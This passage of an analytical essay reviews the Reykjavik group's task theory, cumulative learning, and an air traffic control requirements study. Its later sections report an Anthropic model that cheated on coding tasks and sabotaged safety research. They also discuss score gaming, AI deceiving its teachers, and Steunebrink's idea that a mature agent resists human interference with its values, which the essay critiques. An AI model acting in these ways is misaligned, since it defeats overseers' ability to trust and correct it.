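| Constant power just above 1.152 | just under 5 | about 5.76 | Yes | New calculation |
| Full power for 0.27 seconds, then coasting | about 4.96 | about 2.7 | Yes | New calculation |

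Coasting uses less than half as much energy as constant power. With no friction, the energy used depends only on the car's final speed. A car that gets up to speed at once and then coasts needs to go only slightly faster than the average speed of 1.6, while a car under constant power accelerates all the way and reaches 2.4.

Thórisson and colleagues suggest measuring how easy a task is to fail by dividing the number of action sequences that solve it by the number of all possible sequences. This gives the chance that a performer acting at random would succeed. Suppose the performer picks one power setting for the car at random and keeps it. Any setting below 1.152 is too slow, and any setting above about 2.64 empties the tank before the car arrives, so the chance of success is about 15%.

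For two tasks done one after the other, they multiply the ratios, which would give about 2% for two such drives. But this works only if the second drive starts with a full tank and a stationary car. If the drives share a tank, the second depends on how much energy the first used.

This matters because the group relies on combining small tasks to deal with large ones. They acknowledge that mapping every sequence is feasible only for very small tasks. Even a car set to one of three power levels every quarter of a second has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of settings in five seconds.

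### From an outline to software

In *FraMoTEC*, also from 2016, Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues presented a program for building physical tasks from reusable parts. The parts include objects with mass and friction, motors that use energy to move them, sensors, goals, and rules that the designer can add. For example, the designer can turn a race into a parking task by requiring the car to stop between two points.

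They tried it with a simple program that learned from rewards which action to choose. In the first task, it had to move an object to a target with a 200-watt motor, using at most 60 seconds and 5,000 joules. In the second, it also had to switch on a plotter, which locked the object in place, so switching it on too early was a mistake. After some training from easier starting positions, the program made 200 attempts at each task. A controller written specially for the plotter task did much better but did not improve with practice. That is unsurprising, since its designers had given it the knowledge that the learner had to find.

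In another test, more relevant to the theory, a simple hand-written controller had to bring 10 variables to their targets in one task and 20 in another. The larger task took more time and energy, but less than twice as much. Thorarensen and colleagues concluded that the controller seemed to scale well, but added that the result might also reflect how the environment was built. A finished task theory should be able to distinguish between these explanations.

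FraMoTEC made the most progress on the sixth requirement, construction, and its parts also help with decomposition. For a given task, it could plot the least energy needed for each finishing time, which partly met the third requirement, but it could not predict how an extra goal or dimension would change that minimum. It compared variants of similar tasks, so it did little to meet the first requirement.

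In 2020 the group introduced SAGE, the Simulator for Autonomy and Generality Evaluation. Belenchia's (2021) master's thesis, *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, describes it as an evolution of FraMoTEC that can also test specialised systems. SAGE made it easier to give variants of one task to different kinds of learner, but relating that task to a dissimilar one also requires a theory.

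Belenchia proposed building part of that theory from causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagrams mark which variables the agent can set, which it can observe and which belong to the goal. *About the Intricacy of Tasks* (Eberding, Belenchia and colleagues, 2022) then proposed a measure of how complicated a task is, called intricacy. Intricacy has several dimensions and depends only on the physical properties of the task and its environment. The task's difficulty for a particular learner also depends on what the learner knows. The measure is directly relevant to the first and fourth requirements, but it remained a proposal.

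Belenchia and three colleagues (2022) set out eight principles in *Elements of Task Theory*, which they presented at the 2021 AGI conference. Several concern the level of detail. One can correct a spelling mistake with a word processor or by changing the values of transistors in a computer chip, and almost anyone would find the second harder. They considered an operation that would adjust for such differences but could not say how it would work, so they decided that the level of detail is part of the task and that these are two different tasks. This leaves the second requirement largely unmet, because a theory of abstraction should explain how the two tasks are related.

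Another of the principles conflicts with the 2016 ratio. The group holds that a task stays the same if one adds variables that don't restrict its solutions, such as extra switches in a room where only one works the light. But if a random performer may flip only one switch, adding 19 useless ones cuts its chance of success from certainty to one in twenty. Belenchia and colleagues accept that irrelevant variables can mislead and slow a learner, but they treat this as part of the learner's experience rather than of the task.

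The group also had a method for decomposing tasks that needed no simulator. In 2018 Bieger and Thórisson, who studied air traffic control as a case that year, proposed interviewing an expert about each action in a job and drawing a graph of which actions depend on which. According to Belenchia, one can then divide the job by its actions, variables or functions. The method is practical, but it relies on the expert's judgement, whereas the theory was supposed to provide principles.

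### Five learners and a pole

In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format of the Cart-Pole*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) used SAGE to test how well five learning programs performed when a familiar task changed. The task was to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Thórisson and three colleagues (2015) had warned that pole-balancing was not enough to evaluate systems with many goals, but it suits experiments that change one thing at a time.

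An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 metres from the centre. To succeed, a program had to last an average of 195 steps, or just under four seconds, over 100 attempts in a row. The researchers then swapped the left and right controls, let the program learn again, and swapped them back.

Four of the programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The fifth followed the principles of NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System designed by the AI researcher Pei Wang. All five did far worse when the controls changed. After the controls returned to normal, one of the reinforcement learners also did worse the longer it had practised with them reversed.

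The paper is inconsistent about which learners recovered. In the abstract, Eberding and colleagues write that only the NARS program performed comparably in the first and last phases. In the discussion, they report that two of the reinforcement learners reached the target faster after every swap. Both statements could be true if the first is about performance and the second about the speed of relearning, but Eberding and colleagues don't explain this. They also ran the NARS program only five times, against 30 for most of the others, because they say it behaves deterministically.

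A bigger problem is that the group's own theory counts the body and the level of detail as part of the task. By that standard, the five programs were not doing the same task. The NARS program received each of the four measurements as one of four ranges, so it could distinguish 256 situations. One reinforcement learner could distinguish 2,592, and the other three received exact values. The NARS program also had a third action, not pushing at all. Nobody had a measure of how much easier the coarser versions were, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the learners.

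The experiment does show why the group separates intricacy from difficulty. Swapping left and right produces a mirror image of the original task, so the two should be equally intricate by any sensible physical measure. But the difficulty of the swapped task depended on the learner. Two of the reinforcement learners relearned faster after each swap, while the other two took longer to retrain than to learn the task originally.

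Eberding and colleagues end their survey of earlier work with the hope that standardised tasks and tests will become the norm. This is in tension with the 2016 argument against a standard set, but researchers could pursue both aims by using shared tasks to study particular changes and a task theory to connect the results. The theory is not yet developed enough for this. Thórisson's publication list has no paper with task theory in its title after 2021, although Talevi's 2023 thesis still has a section on it.

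### Proofs and negotiations

Time and energy describe a drive well because a driver can fail by using too much of either. They are much less informative about a mathematical proof. A correct proof and a wrong one of the same length take about the same effort to type, and a short proof may be much harder to find than a long one. Thórisson and colleagues are right that all worthwhile activities of AI systems eventually result in physical events, but those events may have little to do with what makes the task hard.

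Negotiation raises another difficulty. The theory leaves out the mind of the agent being tested, but the other negotiator's mind is part of the environment. To write down $F$, somebody would need a model of how that other person responds to offers, and this model would be most of what a good negotiator knows.

A defender could choose more suitable variables, such as the lines of a proof or the terms of an offer. The formal definitions allow this, and the principle about levels of detail encourages it. But then the drive, the proof and the negotiation no longer share the physical units that were supposed to make different tasks comparable.

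### Human time and demand scales

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people on tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and had AI systems attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each system's results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the system's chance of success is roughly

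$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon, $h$, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and $\beta = 1$, for example, it would complete 20% of eight-hour tasks.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts a proof and a computer program on one scale, which measuring energy could not usefully do, and employers can easily understand the scale. But it does not show why a task takes long. An hour of copying figures counts the same as an hour of looking for an idea. A task that takes people longer may also be no harder for a machine. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand takes four times as many single-digit multiplications as multiplying two three-digit numbers, but a pocket calculator does both equally well.

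In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) use 18 scales to measure what a task demands. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, several kinds of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a question is. A language model rates each test question on every scale according to written rules. The researchers use a system's results to estimate the level of each demand it can handle, then use this profile to predict how it will do on new questions.

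This comes closer to the group's first and fourth requirements than anything built in Reykjavik. Two systems' profiles can be compared even if the systems answered different questions, and the profiles suggest why a system fails, which a time horizon does not. Negotiation can be profiled too, as a task that relies heavily on understanding other minds. But the ratings depend on how well people wrote the rules and how well the model applies them, whereas anyone can check a measurement in joules. An engineer also couldn't use a demand profile or a time horizon to work out how much energy the car needs.

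Neither method uses the Reykjavik group's definitions or physical measures. Influence in the other direction is clearer. Hernández-Orallo's *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) already addressed the difficulty, composition and decomposition of tasks, as part of an attempt to evaluate people, other animals and machines in one framework. Thórisson and colleagues cited related work by Hernández-Orallo in 2016, but objected that research on evaluation had not gone beyond measures of complexity and difficulty.

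## Why would trustworthy AI need understanding and cumulative learning?

Thórisson's group had a practical reason for wanting to test understanding and compare tasks. They expected people to hand more and more important work to AI systems, and they wanted some way to decide which systems to trust with it. Bieger and Thórisson made the argument briefly in 2017, in their paper on testing understanding. A year later, Bieger and Thórisson (2018), in *Requirements for General Intelligence*, applied similar thinking to air traffic control. In outline, the argument is:

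1. Nobody can test an AI system in advance on every situation it will meet, least of all situations that its designers cannot foresee.
2. A system that has learned only surface patterns may fail unpredictably when conditions change, even slightly.
3. A system that understands its task knows what made its knowledge work in the old conditions, so it can adapt that knowledge to new ones or recognise that it is out of its depth.
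4. People should therefore trust a system with important work only if they have evidence that it understands the work.

The evidence about surface patterns came mostly from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture could make a network misclassify it. Steunebrink and colleagues gave the example of classifiers that were highly confident a few orange stripes were a baseball. Testing is always incomplete. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Steunebrink, Thórisson and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed testing a system's understanding as it learned, to decide how far to trust it.

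But a system can understand a task without being aware of its own limits, and the group's definition of understanding doesn't include that awareness. The 2018 paper lists it as a separate requirement, which seems right.

The conclusion is also too strong for narrow jobs. Airliners carry a device that detects an imminent collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. It follows rules that people wrote, and pilots obey it because its job is small enough for engineers to test thoroughly. Bieger and Thórisson accept that memorising can work well when a task never changes, so their argument is best read as applying to jobs where conditions keep changing.

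A harder problem is that an examiner can run only so many tests of understanding, so the group needs success on them to predict success in situations that nobody tried. This is plausible if the examiner changes the causes at work, as with the delays in the adder, because one accurate model covers many cases. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives some support. They proved that an agent that adapts well must contain a causal model, but the argument for trust depends on the converse, that an agent with a causal model will adapt well. The converse doesn't follow, because an agent could have a good model and fail to use it.

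More people now connect understanding with safety. Chen, Grimm and colleagues note in *Machine understanding* that people use evidence about what machines understand to support claims about how safe those machines are.

### Understanding the work and understanding the machine

"Trust requires understanding" can mean that the machine must understand its work or that people must understand the machine. Either can be true without the other. A decision tree sorts cases using a series of simple questions that anyone can read. But a tree that sorts aircraft by speed and distance can't account for a storm if nobody included a question about storms.

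Human air traffic controllers are the reverse case. They understand traffic very well, but nobody can see their reasoning by inspecting their brains. According to Bieger and Thórisson, people trust controllers because they are certified and regularly evaluated, work limited hours and watch each other at work. Bieger and Thórisson thought that no AI system in 2018 had reached the point where most of these checks would apply to it.

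In the 2017 paper, trust depends mainly on the machine's understanding. The 2018 paper has a group of requirements about whether people can follow the machine's decisions, but it covers the machine's own understanding only indirectly, through requirements such as coping with unfamiliar conditions. People's understanding of the machine and the machine's own understanding protect against different failures. Readable reasons help a supervisor catch a bad decision. With good causal models, the machine is less likely to make a bad decision when something new happens and the supervisor has no time to read its reasons.

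### What is cumulative learning?

A system that understands its work today may not understand it next month, because the work can change. Air traffic controllers, for example, can get new directives from one day to the next. Bieger and Thórisson therefore wanted evidence that a system could improve its understanding when necessary, and suggested testing it twice with a period of learning in between.

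In *Cumulative Learning* (2019), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues described the kind of learning this would take. A cumulative learner continually merges new information from many contexts into a single body of knowledge. By default, it merges all new information, whether or not it agrees with what the learner already believes. The learner uses this knowledge to predict, achieve goals and learn further things faster.

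Thórisson and colleagues say that cumulative learners can differ along 14 dimensions, but they list 15. Six are about memory: storing experience, recalling what is relevant, forgetting what matters least, compressing knowledge, merging new knowledge with old, and replacing worse knowledge with better. Four are about timing: how many things the learner can learn at once, how many it can learn in sequence, how often it takes in information, and how often it merges that information with what it knows. The other five are about generality: the kinds of data it accepts, the kinds of knowledge it draws on, whether it can use knowledge for new purposes, whether it learns to learn, and how widely new information improves what it already knows.

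They call the ability to replace worse knowledge defeasibility. Suppose a system has learned to predict when an aircraft will land by dividing its distance $d$ by its airspeed $v$. An aircraft 60 kilometres away at 400 kilometres per hour should land in 9 minutes. Then a headwind of 40 kilometres per hour arrives and the aircraft takes 10. A cumulative learner would not throw the rule away or learn a separate one for windy days. It would correct the rule to

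$$t = \frac{d}{v - w},$$

where $w$ is the headwind. The old rule survives as the special case where $w$ is zero, and everything the system had built on it for calm days still works.

NARS keeps a running record of evidence for each belief. Wang and Li (2016), in *Different Conceptions of Learning*, describe two numbers attached to a belief, its frequency $f$ and its confidence $c$:

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w + k}.$$

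Here $w$ is the total amount of evidence (not the wind), $w^+$ is the part in favour, and $k$ is a constant. With $k = 1$, nine correct predictions out of nine give the old landing rule a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. A failure on the tenth prediction lowers the frequency to 0.9 but raises the confidence to about 0.91, because the system now has more evidence about how often the rule works. No belief becomes certain, so later evidence can always change it.

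Ordinary neural networks had trouble learning cumulatively. Training a network on a second task changes the same connections it used for the first, and may almost wipe out its ability to do the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers can freeze some of the connections or keep retraining on old examples, but Thórisson and colleagues point out that both remedies run into limits of memory and time as tasks accumulate. Many methods also assume that somebody tells the learner when one task ends and another begins, but in ordinary life the boundaries are unclear. Thórisson and colleagues ask whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal or a child, or from playing squash.

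They argue that all these abilities belong in one system, because engineers cannot join mechanisms that rest on incompatible theories. Thórisson and Minsky (2022), in *The Future of AI Research*, likewise call for a single architecture that unifies causal relations, reasoning and cognitive development. The case for systems like AERA is much weaker if engineers can get the same result by adding a memory and other tools to a network.

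### The air traffic control study

The 2018 study looked at arrival control, the part of a controller's job that involves keeping landing aircraft moving efficiently and a safe distance apart. Isavia, which the researchers describe as Iceland's aviation authority, partly funded the work. Bieger and Thórisson chose air traffic control because controllers aim to prevent every crash, not 99.999% of them. An airport might refuse a system that beats people on average if nobody can rule out a bizarre failure. An airport also couldn't hand over the whole job at once, so the system would have to work beside a controller and take on one small task after another.

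The companion report, *A Task Analysis for Automating Arrival Control* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018), includes a simplified version. The system knows each aircraft's speed and distance from the runway, and can tell one to speed up or slow down by 10%. It gets 10 points for each landing and loses 1,000 if another aircraft lands within a minute. The suggested method is to predict the landing times, look for conflicts and then resolve them.

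For example, suppose aircraft B and C are both flying at 400 kilometres per hour, B at 60 kilometres from the runway and C at 64. They will land after 9 and 9.6 minutes, only 36 seconds apart. The system first tests speeding up B, which would then land after about 8.2 minutes. But if aircraft A is due at 7.5 minutes, this creates a new conflict with A. So the system tests slowing C, which would then land after about 10.7 minutes, and slows it if that leaves enough room before the next aircraft, D.

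From the real job, Bieger and Thórisson drew up 19 requirements in four groups:

- **Ways of learning (4):** from examples, without feedback, from rewards, and from teaching.
- **Cumulative learning (5):** learning several tasks, learning in real time, learning throughout its working life, building on old knowledge, and learning from very few examples.
- **Flexibility (7):** separate functions that users can turn off, awareness of its own limits, robustness to change, quick adjustment to new rules, growth through teaching alone, handling time, and coping with a varying number of inputs.
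- **Understandability (3):** readable knowledge, traceable decisions, and parts small enough to verify.

They then judged eight approaches against the list. NARS and AERA met 18 of the 19 requirements and partly met the other, traceability, while deep neural networks failed almost all of them. The companion report used a slightly different list of 21 criteria and came to much the same verdict. These are its marks for six of the eight approaches (inductive programming means working out short programs from examples):

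| Approach | Met | Partly met | Not met | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 1 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Decision trees | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Inductive programming | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| NARS | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AERA | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bieger and Thórisson based their marks on each approach's design and ran none of the approaches on arrival control, even in the simplified version. Thórisson was also one of AERA's developers. Some of the marks look hasty. In the companion report, published in May, reinforcement learning got only partial credit for learning from rewards, even though that is what it does. It got full credit in the July paper.

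A full mark in the July paper meant that an approach met a requirement as it stood or with minimal changes. Yet in May Bieger and Thórisson had estimated that AERA would take at least 24 person-months to get running for the project, because its original team had left the university. They estimated that NARS would take a graduate student about a year. The July paper also had no column for how well a system does the job, although they acknowledged that neural networks often performed very well. The study is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a system than as a ranking.

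### What has changed since 2018?

The verdict on neural networks was partly wrong even then. Recurrent networks could already process sequences of different lengths, so they could handle a varying number of aircraft. Language models have since made more of the verdict outdated. They can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and one model can do many different tasks. Bieger and Thórisson wanted an air traffic controller to be able to tell the system that the minimum separation had changed and have it adjust almost at once, and a language model can take an instruction like that in a sentence.

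Learning from one's own actions in an unfamiliar environment is harder than following an instruction. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests AI systems on this kind of learning.

If a network did well on such a test, that would be evidence against the general claim that networks cannot cope with unfamiliar conditions, but much weaker evidence of cumulative learning. A model can work out the rules of an environment within one session, keep them in its working text, and lose them when the session ends. To test for accumulation, an examiner could give the same system environment A, then B, then A again, as Thórisson's group did with the reversed controls on the cart. Faster progress on B would suggest that the system had built on A, and a score on the second A at least as high as on the first would show that it had not forgotten.

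Most deployed language models keep the same connection strengths until their developers train them again. Developers can give them storage and recall by letting them save notes between sessions. But if a model writes down that headwinds delay landings and never revises its older notes on landing times, it has two separate pieces of knowledge that a cumulative learner would have combined. Whether good note-keeping can close this gap is partly an engineering question, and the answer bears directly on the group's claim that everything has to happen in one architecture.

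Some agents do make lasting changes to themselves by editing their own code, testing the new versions and keeping the ones that perform better. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), this usually stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed set of tests can measure, and a team there has developed a method to get past that point. This is a kind of accumulation, but an agent can get better at improving its code without gathering knowledge about air traffic or anything else in the world.

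Thórisson was still sceptical of language models in 2024. *Are Super-Intelligent Machines Coming?*, a page from IIIM, the institute he directs, quotes him telling MIT Technology Review that "true understanding comes from interaction and experimentation". The institute adds that AI must do more than replicate human responses through "statistical acrobatics". A model that learned an unfamiliar environment by acting in it would meet at least part of his requirement. The page also says AERA carries knowledge from one task to another without outside help, in areas as different as gripping objects with a robot arm and talking about recycling, but it does not compare AERA with other systems.

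### Understanding what people want and wanting it too

A system that passes every test of understanding, learns cumulatively and knows its own limits could still pursue something other than its task, even if it understands the task and what people want from it. If its aims are bad, better understanding makes it more dangerous. A con artist, for example, has to understand a victim's wishes very well.

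The simplified arrival task contains a small version of the problem. Its score rewards landings and penalises conflicts but does not count delay. A system built to maximise that score could keep aircraft apart by slowing them far more than necessary, even if it understood that passengers did not want to be delayed. Bieger and Thórisson planned to count delays and fuel in a fuller evaluation, but any such list may leave something out.

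An 80,000 Hours interview with Owain Evans, who studies how AI systems generalise, describes a more serious case. Anthropic trained a model in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers then had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. The sabotage is hard to explain as a failure to understand what the work was for.

The 2017 argument for trust doesn't address the possibility that a system could understand people's goals and still work against them, as a con artist does. Such a system would pass the test in Bieger and Thórisson's footnote, which says people should make sure that a highly capable system truly understands "its (and our) goals".

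In *About Understanding and Values*, the slides for a talk, Steunebrink wrote that "understanding is not enough" and that an agent must also be compelled to keep to its values. He still thought understanding necessary, because an agent can respect an ethical limit only if it understands how a chain of actions and events could lead to breaking it (Steunebrink 2017, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*). For example, an arrival system that can't predict landing times will break the one-minute rule even if keeping it is one of its goals. The best defense of the group's position seems to be that trust requires both understanding and good aims.

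### Can an agent grow into good values?

The group comes closest to answering the objection with a class of systems that Steunebrink and his co-authors called experience-based AI, of which AERA is the existing example. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016), the Future of Life Institute recommended a $196,650 grant for the project.

The usual approach at the time was to look for a mathematical proof that a self-modifying system would stay safe. Steunebrink and colleagues objected that such a proof depends on its assumptions, and that nobody can write down complete and accurate assumptions about the real world. They also doubted that anyone could specify a perfect goal. They propose instead to let the system change itself in many tiny steps and to judge each step by experience. A new piece of knowledge starts with low confidence and may only make predictions. If those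 predictions prove reliable, it can influence what the system does. If they don't, the system eventually deletes it.

People give the system goals to reach and states to avoid (constraints), and can revise both while it runs. Before the system commits to a sub-goal, it simulates the consequences and checks whether they conflict with the constraints. It cannot rewrite the part of itself that turns goals into actions.

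Teachers then test the system repeatedly as it grows. They put it under pressure by setting tasks that it can barely complete without breaking a constraint, starting where a failure would do little harm. As conditions worsen, its performance may decline gradually, which gives people some warning. It may also fail suddenly, but a system that understands its situation should foresee this and report that its confidence is dropping. Steunebrink and colleagues consider such reports a way for a system to earn trust.

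None of this yet makes the agent care about the constraints, so Steunebrink proposes a "sensitivity period", something like childhood, when the agent readily accepts constraints from its teachers. As the agent learns how each constraint relates to the rest of the world, its understanding of the constraint stabilizes and the constraint becomes a value. Changing the value later would create contradictions throughout the agent's knowledge, which should protect it from corruption. Steunebrink adds that all this must happen before the agent is able, by force or persuasion, to stop someone from switching it off.

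The weak point is the step from consistency to good values. A body of knowledge can be consistent and still contain terrible aims. Checking for contradictions would protect those aims just as well as good ones, so the approach depends on whether the teachers instil the right values and can tell that they have succeeded. Steunebrink and colleagues say that the tests must build confidence before the system is capable of deception. But a system that understands its teachers well may be able to deceive them early on, and they may not notice. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* also concedes that, although the system cannot delete the goals its designers gave it, careful design cannot rule out subtler ways around them, such as altering its own hardware.

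The paper and the talk also conflict. In the paper, people must be able to revise an agent's constraints because its designers are not perfectly wise. But in the talk, a mature agent becomes less open to new constraints and should resist even people who give it tasks that violate its values. If its teachers got a value slightly wrong, this resistance would make the mistake hard to correct. One could let the agent refuse harmful tasks but never resist being retrained or switched off, though in his slides Steunebrink also calls for it to protect its values from human interference.

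Neither the paper nor the talk reports an experiment on any of this. S1's interviews did not test whether it would keep a value under pressure. In *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, Davey (2016) quotes Steunebrink as saying that "a lot of work remains" on how to teach and test ethical values, and on how to ensure an agent is compelled to protect them.
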